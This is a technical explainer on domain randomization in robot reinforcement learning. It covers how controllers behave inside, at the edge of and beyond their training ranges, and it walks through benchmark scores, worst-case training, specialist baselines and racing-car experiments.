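# Interpolation and extrapolation in domain randomization: how learned controllers behave inside, at the edge of and beyond their training ranges

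## What does it mean to be inside or outside a randomization range?

Domain randomization trains a robot controller in simulation while repeatedly changing physical quantities such as the robot's mass, the friction under its feet and the delay between a command and the motor's response. Each value is drawn from a range that an engineer has chosen. Engineers hope that a controller that copes with all these simulated robots will also cope with the real one, whose exact mass, friction and delay nobody knows. But a real robot can leave these ranges, for example when it carries a heavier box or steps on spilled oil, and the controller must then act under conditions that its training never included. Experiments are needed to find out whether it then performs slightly worse or falls over, but the answer depends on what "inside" and "outside" mean, and people use these words in more than one sense.

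### How a controller learns in simulation

A controller, or policy, is a function that turns sensor readings into actions many times a second. It is now nearly always a neural network. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. The network runs 50 times a second. It takes in the joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity and a target pose, and outputs the joint angles the robot should move to. A simpler loop turns those angles into motor commands 200 times a second.

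The network learns these responses through reinforcement learning, rather than an engineer writing them by hand. The engineer supplies a reward, a rule that scores each time step. For the G1, the rule gives points for staying close to a recorded human motion and for not falling, and takes points away for jerky actions and for joints at their limits. One attempt, from a starting pose to a fall or a time limit, is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return. The training algorithm runs many episodes with some randomness in the actions, then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to a better return than expected more likely. This takes a lot of data. Zeng and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots on each graphics processor and used up to 64 processors at once.

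A physical robot could not fall over that often. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the advantages of simulation (speed, safety, thousands of copies in parallel) and the ways it differs from reality. Real materials deform on contact and their friction changes with sliding speed, while simulators usually use point contacts and simplified friction laws. A simulated motor typically delivers its torque at once, while a real one lags and has play in its gears. Battery voltage sags under load, which lowers the maximum torque. Messages arrive late, and parts warm up and wear. Even when the simulator's equations are right, their parameters may be wrong, because friction and inertia are hard to measure and drift over time. Reinforcement learning aggravates these problems because, if a simulator error happens to make an odd movement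 score well, training strengthens that movement, which then fails on the real machine.

Domain randomization trains a controller across a spread of possible simulated robots, rather than measuring the real robot better and correcting the simulator. The best-known early demonstration on a robot arm is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), which randomized 95 parameters while a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a target. On the real arm, the best controller succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A simpler network without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials when trained with randomization and in none of 10 when trained without it. Peng and colleagues credit Antonova and others with an earlier transfer of the same kind, in which a Baxter robot pivoted objects in its gripper.

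### The objective and the training box

Call each randomized quantity a factor, write ξ for the full list of factor values, and write π for the controller. Let J(π, ξ) be the return that the controller collects on average when the factors have the values ξ. Ordinary training fixes ξ at the engineer's best guess and maximizes J there. Domain randomization maximizes an average over a probability distribution p:

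choose π to maximize ∫ J(π, ξ) p(ξ) dξ

The simulator draws ξ from p and runs an episode, and the average over many episodes approximates the integral. According to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), the usual practice is to draw a new ξ for each episode, whereas older methods from robust control fixed their samples at the start. Zeng and colleagues draw the physical factors once, at the start of training, and presumably get variety from the number of robots running in parallel. The engineer chooses p by judgment. In the words of *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this choice specifies "the range of variations against which robustness is sought".

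Usually, each factor i has a training range from aᵢ to bᵢ, and the simulator draws each factor independently and uniformly from its range. The possible combinations form a training box with one dimension per factor, so two factors give a rectangle and three give a block. If V is the product of the widths bᵢ − aᵢ, then p(ξ) equals 1/V inside the box and 0 outside it.

Because parameters outside the box have zero weight in the objective, a controller's behavior there doesn't affect its score. Two controllers that act identically for every ξ in the box but differently outside it get the same score, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. Any competence outside the box is a by-product of training inside it.

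Because training maximizes the average score over the box, the trained controller can also fail at values inside the training range. Suppose controller A scores 90 points everywhere in the box, while controller B scores 100 over 95% of it and falls immediately, scoring 0, in the remaining 5%. B averages 95 points, so it is the better controller by this measure despite failing in part of the range.

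The table lists some real ranges to give a sense of scale. Besides the G1 work, it draws on three papers from 2026. *SSR* covers humanoids crossing varied terrain, *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong) covers a four-legged Unitree Go2 that carries loads along narrow beams, and *ELEVATE* covers a Go2 with an arm on its back.

| Source | Robot | Friction coefficient | Added mass | Another factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
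| Zeng and colleagues | humanoid | static 0.3–1.6, dynamic 0.3–1.2 | 0 to 1 kg on the hands | center of mass shifted by up to 5 cm |
| *SSR* | humanoid | 0.2–1.25 | −2 to 12.5 kg on the base | action delay of 0–2 control steps |
| Ren and colleagues | Go2 | 0.3–1.6 | 0 to 8 kg in a basket | action delay of 0, 5 or 10 ms |
| *ELEVATE* | Go2 with arm | static 0.6–1.4, dynamic 0.5–1.2 | −1 to 3 kg on the base | motor stiffness 0.8–1.2 times nominal |

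The last two rows concern the same model of robot. Five extra kilograms on its back and a floor with a static friction of 0.5 are each inside the range in one project and outside it in the other, because the two groups of engineers chose different ranges.

Drawing each factor uniformly and independently from a box is the default, but some projects sample differently. Peng and colleagues drew several factors on a logarithmic scale. Joint damping ran from 0.2 to 20 times its normal value, so half of the draws fell below 2 times normal, compared with about 9% under uniform sampling. Other projects link factors because some corners of the box are physically impossible. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes the standard friction routine of Isaac Lab, a simulation toolkit. The routine draws static and dynamic friction independently, then lowers the dynamic value wherever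 it exceeds the static one, since a sliding surface should not grip harder than a resting one. Applied to the G1 ranges in the table, that rule would alter about 35% of all draws. Ren and colleagues link mass and balance by stacking up to eight one-kilogram items at random in the simulated basket and computing the total mass, center of mass and inertia from the pile.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines "inside" more strictly, in terms of the robot's motion. A real robot belongs to the training family if some ξ in the distribution reproduces how its state changes from one moment to the next. Read literally, this puts almost every real robot outside, because ranges for mass, friction and delay don't account for a sagging battery or a flexing leg. In practice, people call a hardware test "inside" when the factors they can measure fall within their ranges,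 a criterion that is exact in a simulator but approximate on hardware.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and the case in between

The standard vocabulary comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. "Zero-shot" means that the controller gets no further training before the test. They call ξ the context, and it changes only between episodes. A generalization problem consists of one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and its difficulty depends on where the test contexts lie relative to the training contexts.

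The survey's example has two factors, friction and the strength of gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a plot of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The controller trains on low friction and on low gravity, but never on both together. The table classifies the survey's test points, written as (friction, gravity), and shows how each would be classified if training had drawn both factors independently from 0.5 to 1.

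| Test point | Training on the two lines | Training on the full box |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | interpolation | interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) | combinatorial interpolation | interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | single-factor extrapolation | single-factor extrapolation |
| (1.1, 1.5) | full extrapolation | full extrapolation |

Interpolation means testing a controller within the region that training covered. In combinatorial interpolation, each factor's value appeared in training, but not in that combination. Extrapolation means testing with at least one factor outside its training range. Single-factor extrapolation moves one factor outside its range, and full extrapolation moves every factor outside.

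The survey uses these terms more loosely in two places. Its text classifies (0.2, 0.5) as full extrapolation, although only friction is outside its range and its diagram distinguishes the two cases. The survey also gives two conflicting definitions of combinatorial interpolation. The first covers values seen separately but never together, and the second covers points in the convex hull of the training set, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. For the two lines, that hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity sum to at least 1.5, and both of the survey's examples fall outside it. The first definition fits the examples and is more useful for controllers.

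The diagram has three panels. In the first, the training contexts fill a rectangle. A patch inside the rectangle marks interpolation, patches outside one factor's range mark single-factor extrapolation, and a patch outside both ranges marks full extrapolation. In the second panel, the factors are linked, so the training region has a notch, which marks combinatorial interpolation. In the third, the training region is just the two lines of the friction-and-gravity example. Kirk and colleagues consider this the hardest case for every kind of generalization, since nothing in training shows that the two factors can vary independently.

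The first panel applies to domain randomization. Independent draws from a box can land anywhere in it, so in principle every new combination of values within the training ranges is interpolation. With dozens of factors, though, no practical number of episodes comes near most of the combinations.

Sources differ on what to expect beyond the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason why a standard method should handle wholly unseen values correctly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) is a little more optimistic, stating that randomization can help when the real system falls "within, or near" the trained variations, but offers no guarantee for arbitrary conditions. Neither the objective nor the taxonomy can determine how far "near" extends.

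### Three boundaries

If payload alone increases from zero, it passes three limits. These are easy to confuse in reports of success or failure "outside the training range".

The engineer sets the edge of the training range in a configuration file and can choose any number the simulator accepts, even a physically impossible one. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) allows the body mass of a simulated quadruped to range from 0 to 200 kg, although no real robot can have a body mass of zero.

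The tolerance limit is the most extreme value at which a given controller still does its task. Nobody chooses it, and it can only be found by testing. Ren and colleagues trained six controllers on the same payloads, 0 to 8 kg, and then tested each on crossing a beam 8 cm wide with sandbags stacked on the robot's left side. The plainest of the six, which has no memory and no estimate of the load, crossed in 41.7% of trials at 8 kg. The full LOAD controller, which infers the load from the robot's recent motion, crossed in 95.3% at 8 kg and in 69.8% at 10 kg. If doing the task means crossing in more than half of trials, the plain controller's tolerance limit is below the 8 kg edge of the training range, and LOAD's is beyond that edge, above 10 kg.

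These figures depend on the pass mark and on the rest of the test setup. If the pass mark is 90% success, LOAD's limit drops to somewhere between 8 and 10 kg. When Ren and colleagues replaced the simulator's exact height map with a depth camera, LOAD's success on the same beam was about 63% at only 6 kg. On hardware, with a 15 cm beam, the heaviest load it carried was 9 kg on one side and 11 kg spread evenly. A tolerance limit is therefore a surface in the space of all the factors, and a single number gives the limit for one factor with the others held fixed.

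The one-sided loading may explain part of the plain controller's trouble at 8 kg. The basket has room for six stacks, two of them on the left. If every item were equally likely to land on any stack, all eight would land on the left in about one eight-item load out of 6,500. The test mass was within the training range, at its very end, but training would seldom have produced this arrangement.

The physical limit is the point past which no controller could succeed. *FATE* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for robots, formally defines a task as physically impossible when the set of policies that accomplish it is empty. It separates this from the case where working policies exist but are so rare, or so far from where the search begins, that training never finds them. In both cases, an engineer watching the training run sees a return that does not rise.

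That makes the physical limit hard to locate from experiments. If any controller succeeds at a given payload, the limit must be higher, but even repeated failures prove very little. Dai and colleagues had a two-legged robot that failed while carrying 15 kg until they adapted its controller, so the robot's physical limit was higher than the original controller's tolerance limit. A manufacturer's rating does not establish the physical limit either, because it is a recommendation for use and may leave a margin. Unitree gives maximum payloads of about 10 to 12 kg for the Go2 variants, and the 11 kg beam crossing came close to that figure.

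Simple physics sometimes limits what any controller can do. A foot that holds only by friction slides on any slope whose tangent exceeds the friction coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.2, the bottom of the *SSR* range, it slides on any slope steeper than about 11 degrees. If a training course required the robot to stand still on a 15-degree ramp, no controller could succeed at the low end of that friction range.

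By definition, the tolerance limit cannot lie beyond the physical limit, but the edge of the training range can fall anywhere relative to the two. If it falls short of the tolerance limit, as with LOAD at a 50% pass mark, the controller extrapolates successfully for some distance past the edge. If it falls between the two limits, as with the plain controller on the beam, the controller fails on some values it trained on, although a better one would succeed. If it falls past the physical limit, as on the ramp, some training episodes are impossible for any controller.

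A failure outside the training range has at least two possible explanations. What the controller learned may not work at the test value, or the task may have become impossible for any controller, given the robot's body and motors. To tell these apart, a tester can train a second controller, called a specialist, at the test value itself and see whether it succeeds where the first one failed.

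## How can a test show whether a controller extrapolates?

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made the first systematic comparison of learned controllers inside and outside their training ranges in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier papers had used different tasks, ranges and scores, so nobody could compare their results. The algorithms are now old, and each controller trained for only 15,000 episodes. Zeng and colleagues, who simulate 8,192 robots on one graphics processor, would pass that total within two episodes per robot. The benchmark is still worth studying because its results depend heavily on how it defines and scores extrapolation, and anyone who designs such a test today faces the same choices.

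### Six tasks in three versions

Four of the six simulated tasks are textbook control problems. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright for at least 195 of 200 time steps. In MountainCar, a car must reach a hilltop within 110 steps. In Acrobot, a hanging chain of two links must swing its tip above a bar within 80 steps. In Pendulum, the controller must hold a pendulum within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps. The other two tasks use walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, which must each cover 20 meters.

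Packer and colleagues scored each episode as a success or a failure instead of using the return, because a robot with a heavier torso uses more energy, which lowers the return even if the robot walks just as far.

Each task has three versions. The fixed version uses default factor values, the random version draws each factor from a training range around its default, and the extreme version draws each factor from just outside that range. The table gives the values for two tasks.

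| Task | Factor | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | length | 1 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5 |
| Pendulum | mass | 1 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5 |
| Hopper | motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Hopper | torso density | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| Hopper | friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Packer and colleagues set these numbers by hand so that a controller trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The drops they found therefore result partly from that choice.

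They tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, each alone and combined with each of two methods meant to improve generalization, for six algorithms in total. The first method, EPOpt, concentrates training on the environments where the controller does worst. The second, RL², feeds past actions and rewards into a network with memory, so that the controller can adjust to its current environment. For each algorithm and task, they trained a controller on each version and tested it on all three, with 1,000 episodes or trials per test. They ran everything five times and tuned each algorithm's settings only on the version used for training.

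Three scores summarize the resulting nine success rates. The default score is the success rate when training and testing both use the fixed version, and the interpolation score is the rate when both use the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three rates: fixed training with random testing, fixed training with extreme testing, and random training with extreme testing. The table gives success rates in percent. The controllers are plain feed-forward networks, except for RL², which needs memory.

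| Algorithm | Task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | average of six | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | average of six | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | average of six | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | average of six | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| RL² with A2C | average of six | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | average of six | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |
| PPO | Hopper | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
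| EPOpt with PPO | Hopper | 58.6 | 80.8 | 21.4 |
| A2C | MountainCar | 79.8 | 84.1 | 89.7 |

Plain A2C and PPO, trained on varied environments, interpolated fairly well but did worse at extrapolation. These results are averages, and scores differed widely between tasks. On CartPole, A2C had an extrapolation score of 93.6%. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 95.0% inside the training range but had an extrapolation score of only 38.5%. On Hopper, PPO failed in most episodes even inside the training range, so much of its trouble there began before any factor left that range. RL² often failed to produce a working controller even for the fixed version of a task, although with A2C on Pendulum it scored 99.8% at interpolation and 81.8% at extrapolation.

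### Training on the worst tenth

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, wanted to stop a high average over the training box from hiding failures in part of it. Their objective counts only the environments where the controller currently does worst:

choose π to maximize the mean of J(π, ξ) over those ξ where J(π, ξ) ≤ y

Here y is the return that a chosen fraction of environments, typically a tenth, falls below. In the earlier example, controller B had a higher average than controller A despite failing in 5% of the box. But those failures make up half of B's worst tenth, so B averages only 50 points there, against A's 90.

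In each round of training, the simulator draws 240 sets of factor values and runs one episode with each. The algorithm discards the 90% of episodes with the highest returns and updates the controller from the other 24. In the early rounds, however, it uses all 240 episodes, because discarding the best ones from the start made learning unstable. A controller that can't yet do the task needs its few good episodes to improve.

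Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a simulated hopper with varying torso mass, friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested it on a grid of these values. A return above about 2,500 roughly means that the hopper kept hopping for the whole episode without falling. Training on all episodes gave an average return of 3,224 and a 10th percentile of 1,354. Training on only the worst tenth of episodes lowered the average to 3,063 but raised the 10th percentile to 2,848. A controller trained only at the central values averaged 1,710.

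These results mostly concern robustness inside the training ranges, but one experiment tested extrapolation in a single factor, torso mass. Training kept the mass at 6 and varied the other three factors. The controller still handled a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass.

EPOpt had mixed results in the 2018 benchmark. Combined with PPO, it doubled both scores on Hopper and raised the extrapolation score on HalfCheetah from 38.5% to 53.4%. It lowered the extrapolation score on CartPole from 86.2% to 73.6% and made little difference on Acrobot and MountainCar. Combined with A2C, it almost never learned anything. Packer and colleagues noticed that the gains came on the three tasks with continuous actions (a force of any size, rather than a push left or right) and concluded that EPOpt needs continuous actions.

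Training on fewer episodes may also have contributed. Their 15,000 episodes, at 100 per round, allowed 150 rounds. Only the last 50 rounds used just the worst tenth of episodes, so those updates used about 500 episodes in total. Rajeswaran's hopper comparison had 100 such rounds, each using 24 episodes, for a total of 2,400.

Training on the worst cases can also waste updates on impossible ones. If no controller could succeed in a tenth of the training box, EPOpt would spend most of its updates there. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes the extreme version, in which an algorithm rewarded only for lowering a controller's return does best by generating environments that are impossible or too hard to learn from.

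### What the extrapolation score combines

The extrapolation score combines three success rates, but only one comes from a controller trained with domain randomization. The other two come from controllers trained on a single fixed environment. The rate for random training with extreme testing is the one that shows what happens beyond the edge of a randomization range, and the combined score obscures it. Because the score is the cube root of the product of the three rates, doubling that rate alone from 40% to 80% raises the score by only 26%.

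If any of the three rates is zero, the whole score is zero. PPO did not solve the fixed version of Pendulum in any of its five runs, and its extrapolation score there was 0, although it averaged 31.8% in the random version after randomized training. Over all six tasks, A2C's average extrapolation score is about 15 points higher than PPO's, but nearly all of that gap comes from Pendulum. Without Pendulum, the averages are 58.4% for A2C and 58.0% for PPO. Pendulum also accounts for about 9 of the 11 points that EPOpt added to PPO's average extrapolation score.

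The extreme version also puts every factor outside its range at once. On a plot of Pendulum's length against its mass, the random version is a square in the middle and the extreme version is four smaller squares at its corners. Together they cover half of the larger square from 0.5 to 1.5, leaving untested the half where one factor is outside its range and the other inside. With Hopper's three factors, the untested share is 75%. A real robot picking up a heavier box on an ordinary floor is an example of an untested case.

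Kirk and colleagues expect a test to get harder as more factors leave their ranges, and Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method trains a controller in one default environment while a second algorithm adjusts the reward to improve scores in 25 others, where two physical factors range from 0.1 to 3 times their defaults. They tested the controllers on four simulated tasks, using 15-by-15 grids of settings that reached 4.5 times the defaults. Returns stayed high on most tasks when one factor was above 3 times its default and the other was inside the range, but dropped sharply when both were far above 3 times their defaults. If the grid values are evenly spaced, 100 of the 225 settings have one factor outside the range and 25 have both. A test built like the extreme version would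 have drawn only from those 25 and missed the region where the method worked.

The score also doesn't show how performance changes with distance from the random range. Pendulum's upper extreme interval runs from 1.25, where the random range ends, to 1.5. Suppose that only the length varied and a controller scored 50% in that interval. It might have succeeded every time up to 1.375 and never beyond, or half of the time at every length.

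On MountainCar, extrapolation scores were higher than interpolation scores, at 89.7% against 84.1% for A2C and 90.2% against 84.1% for PPO. Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme settings were easier, and maps of the reward at each setting supported this. The default push is 0.001. The random range runs from 0.0005 to 0.005, and the extreme intervals are 0.0001 to 0.0005 and 0.005 to 0.01. About 93% of extreme draws fall in the upper interval because it is much longer. These draws give the car at least five times its normal push, which often gets it up the hill in far fewer than 110 steps. On Pendulum, the maps showed that the extreme settings were harder. The extrapolation score therefore depends on both the difficulty of the test environments and how well the controller extrapolates, and the score alone cannot separate these two effects.

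### Sweeps and grids

A sweep avoids the pooling by changing one factor in small steps while the others stay fixed. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) ran such sweeps on a controller trained only on the default Pendulum, varying each factor in turn from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default value. Changing the range of starting angles made almost no difference. Performance worsened fairly smoothly towards both ends of the range of pendulum lengths. The task became hard abruptly when the cap on the pendulum's speed fell below about 0.7 times the default. An average over all these settings would have hidden both the gradual and the abrupt change.

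To compare factors measured in different units, a tester can express distance in widths of the training range. For a range from a to b and a test value x above it, the distance is

δ = (x − b) / (b − a)

and for a value below the range it is (a − x) / (b − a). Pendulum's extremes end at δ = 0.5, while MountainCar's strongest push lies at about 1.1. For a factor where ratios matter more than differences, such as damping, logarithms of a, b and x may make more sense. The original units belong in the report as well, since a wide training range makes any excess look small: two extra kilograms are half a width past a range of 0 to 4 kg but only a tenth of a width past a range of 0 to 20 kg.

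Each training run needs its own curve, because averaging can make abrupt failures look gradual. Suppose five identically trained controllers fail completely above 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 kg. Their average success rate falls by 20 points per kilogram, even though each controller fails abruptly. Real runs can differ this much. EPOpt with PPO on Hopper has a default score of 58.6% with a standard deviation of 47.5 points over five runs, about what three nearly perfect controllers and two complete failures would give. Reporting each controller's tolerance limit, as later experiments on a quadruped do, avoids the problem if the pass mark is stated.

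Success rates can also make a gradual decline look abrupt. A walker that slows steadily as its load grows may reach the 20-meter mark in every episode until it becomes too slow to finish within the time limit, after which it fails every time. A test that records distance or return alongside success can show both the gradual slowing and the abrupt rise in failures.

Sweeps that vary one factor at a time miss interactions between factors. On CartPole, Benjamins and colleagues found that slow control updates combined with extreme pole lengths were the hardest settings. When they varied pole length and gravity instead, a controller that received neither value as an input did much better, and they suspect that the two effects cancel. This is plausible because a longer pole tips over more slowly and stronger gravity makes it tip faster. A full grid, which tests every value of one factor with every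 value of the other, can show both kinds of interaction. In 2025, researchers used such a grid for simulated racing cars in the game Gran Turismo.

A grid also makes the labels "interpolation" and "extrapolation" less important, which helps because papers define them differently. Benjamins and colleagues call a test interpolation when at least part of the test setting lies inside the training distribution, and extrapolation only when all of it lies outside. Read literally, this definition would count a friction value far beyond its training range as interpolation if gravity stayed within its own.

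### Subtracting what a specialist achieves

Even a complete grid of returns can't separate a controller that has stopped working well from a task that has become harder. For that, the tester needs a specialist. Write πₓ for the one trained at factor values ξ. Then

loss from extrapolation at ξ = J(πₓ, ξ) − J(π, ξ)

or the specialist's return minus the controller's return, both measured in the same environment. Benjamins and colleagues call the average of this difference over a set of environments the optimality gap. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) calls a closely related quantity regret, and uses it to choose training environments that are hard for one controller but manageable for another.

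In an example with invented numbers, a simulated quadruped trains with payloads from 0 to 10 kg and can earn up to 100 points per episode. A tester then increases the payload and trains a specialist controller at each new value.

| Payload | Distance past the edge (δ) | Controller's return | Specialist's return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0 | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| 12 kg | 0.2 | 76 | 81 | 5 |
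| 14 kg | 0.4 | 64 | 69 | 5 |
| 16 kg | 0.6 | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| 20 kg | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Between 10 and 16 kg, the controller's return falls by 35 points, but its loss relative to the specialists hardly changes. The robot is slower because its motors are carrying more weight, and training at 16 kg would have gained only 4 points. Without the specialists, the drop in return would look like a failure to extrapolate. The opposite error is possible in MountainCar, where the success rate may hide a real loss. If a much stronger push lets a specialist reach the hilltop in 20 steps and the randomized controller takes 60, both count as successes.

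The loss should always be reported with the two returns used to calculate it, as the last row of the table shows. At 20 kg the loss is almost zero because both controllers fall over. The robot may be past its physical limit, or the specialist's training may have failed. In either case, the small loss is not evidence that the controller extrapolates well.

A controller usually loses some performance inside its training range as well. Benjamins and colleagues drew 64 pole lengths for CartPole between half and one and a half times the standard length, trained one general controller on all of them and a specialist on each, and tested at those same lengths. The specialists scored at least 30 points higher on average, and the general controller completed around 40% fewer episodes. Extrapolation could not have caused this gap, because every test length was also a training length. Videos from Packer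 and colleagues suggest how such a loss can arise. HalfCheetah controllers trained on more varied settings took shorter, stiffer strides, which slowed them down but seemed to protect them from falls. A tester should therefore measure the loss at the edge of the training range first, and attribute only the further loss beyond the edge to extrapolation. In the invented example, there is no further loss up to 14 kg.

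Part of the loss may be unavoidable for any single controller. If the correct response to the same sensor readings is a hard push with a heavy load and a gentle one with a light load, a controller with no memory and no information about the load must get at least one of them wrong. Benjamins and colleagues prove more generally that a controller that is optimal in every environment is guaranteed to exist only if it receives the factor values as inputs. A specialist avoids this conflict because it operates in only one environment, so a memoryless controller may be unable to match the specialists it is compared with.

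The comparison also depends on how well the specialists perform. PPO trained on the fixed version of Pendulum was in effect a specialist for the default values, and it scored 0%. Subtracting a randomized controller's score from that would have given a loss of zero or less, however poor the controller. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* notes that regret has the same weakness, because if the second controller stops improving, the first only has to match it. A specialist can't exceed the best possible return, so the true gap is at least as large as the measured one, apart from sampling noise.

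One remedy is to start the specialist from the trained controller. *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning* (2022) does this when a general controller stops improving, copying it and training each copy on a smaller set of environments. A copy may inherit habits that further training doesn't remove, so a tester should also train some specialists from scratch and keep the best of all of them. The final comparison should use fresh episodes, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. It should also compare average returns. The regret estimate in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* subtracts one controller's average return from another's best single-episode return, which in a noisy environment gives a positive difference even when the two controllers are identical.

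The loss and the distance past the edge are connected by a theorem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Let d be the distance from the test environment to the nearest training environment. Let ε be the most that the controller falls short of the best possible return in any training environment, and let L be the most that any controller's return can change per unit of distance. Then

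loss ≤ ε + 2Ld

This holds because moving the best controller for the test environment to the nearest training environment lowers its return by at most Ld. There, the trained controller is at most ε behind it. Moving the trained controller to the test environment lowers its return by at most another Ld. With L at 5 points per kilogram and ε at 5 points, the trained controller could fall up to 25 points short of the best one at a payload 2 kg past the edge, five times the loss in the invented table. The bound guarantees a gradual decline only if L is small for every controller, and L is very large if a robot walks at 12 kg but falls at 12.1 kg. Ordinary randomization doesn't guarantee a small ε either, since it maximizes only the average return.

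Training a specialist for every cell of a 15 by 15 grid, with five runs each, would take 1,125 runs per task. Far fewer specialists give most of the benefit if they are trained at the edge of the range and at the points on a sweep just before and after the controller's return drops.

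## What happens when simulated controllers cross the edge of their ranges?

In recent simulation experiments, some controllers' performance barely changes half a range width past the edge of their training range, while others lose most of their score over the same distance.

### A racing car with variable power and mass

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues ran the Gran Turismo test mentioned earlier in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2026). They took a fairly standard racing car and, in each training episode, drew its engine power and mass from 75 to 125% of the default values. They tested the controllers on a 21-by-21 grid covering 50 to 150% of the defaults. The farthest tests are half a range width past the edge (δ = 0.5), as far as the Pendulum extremes in Packer's benchmark. Of the 441 settings, 121 lie inside the training box and 320 outside. In 220 of the outside settings,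 only one factor is outside its range, a case that Packer's extreme version left out.

The test included five kinds of controller, all trained on the same randomized car. One, the memoryless controller, receives only the current observation. Another, the history controller, also receives the last 50 observations and actions. A third, the true-factor controller, receives the current observation and the car's actual power and mass, even during the test.

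The other two, RMA (Rapid Motor Adaptation) and SPARC, use the true values only in training. An expert network turns those values into a short code that helps it choose actions. An adapter network learns to estimate the code from the last 50 observations and actions by minimizing the squared difference between its estimate and the expert's code. In the test, the estimate replaces the code. RMA trains the expert first, freezes it and then trains the adapter. SPARC trains both at once, and the controller that uses the estimated code drives the car throughout training.

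The table gives the results over three training runs. The lap-time ratio is the controller's lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver in the same car, so lower is better. An unfinished lap counts as 2.0.

| Controller | Finished inside | Finished outside | Unfinished outside, of 960 | Ratio inside | Ratio outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 99.7% | 98.8% | 12 | 0.992 | 1.013 |
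| History | 100% | 98.3% | 16 | 0.987 | 1.014 |
| RMA | 100% | 99.2% | 8 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| SPARC | 100% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| True-factor | 100% | 99.3% | 7 | 0.981 | 0.996 |

Every controller finished more than 98% of the outside settings. The memoryless controller, which is the plainest form of domain randomization, averaged 98.8% over three training runs. The spread that Grooten and colleagues report for it is possible only if one run failed in 12 of the 320 settings and the other two finished all of them.

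The lap-time ratios combine a small slowdown with a penalty for unfinished laps, which occurred in a few settings. Without the unfinished laps, every controller's ratio rises by only 0.008 to 0.011 outside the training box, which means that lap times worsened by about 1% relative to the built-in driver's.

Most of those failures were in one corner of the grid, among light cars with powerful engines. RMA, the history controller and the memoryless controller all failed there, while SPARC failed in only one extreme setting. Power per kilogram reaches at most 1.7 times its default within the training box (125% power with 75% mass), but 3 times its default in the far corner of the grid. Heavy cars with weak engines are just as far outside the box, but they caused much less trouble.

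The built-in driver partly substitutes for a specialist controller as a baseline. It follows a preset line with classical control methods and drives every version of the car, so dividing by its lap time removes much of the effect of the car's own speed. But it isn't a trained specialist, so the ratio can't be used to tell how fast a controller trained at 150% power and 50% mass would have been.

### Unusual cars and a change in the game's physics

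Grooten and colleagues found larger performance losses when they changed the whole car. They ranked the game's roughly 500 cars by how unusual they were in mass, size, weight distribution, drive train and other features. They trained the controllers on the most ordinary 80% and tested them on both those cars and the other 20%, which included a racing kart, a pickup truck and a very fast concept car. The table shows the percentage of cars that finished a lap, with training cars before the slash and unusual cars after it.

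| Controller | Grand Valley (5.1 km) | Nürburgring (25.4 km) | Catalunya Rallycross (1.1 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 100 / 95.1 | 95.9 / 81.9 | 100 / 100 |
| History | 99.7 / 92.6 | 97.5 / 86.7 | 100 / 99.3 |
| RMA | 99.8 / 97.1 | 88.0 / 78.0 | 99.8 / 100 |
| SPARC | 99.8 / 98.1 | 95.9 / 89.0 | 100 / 100 |
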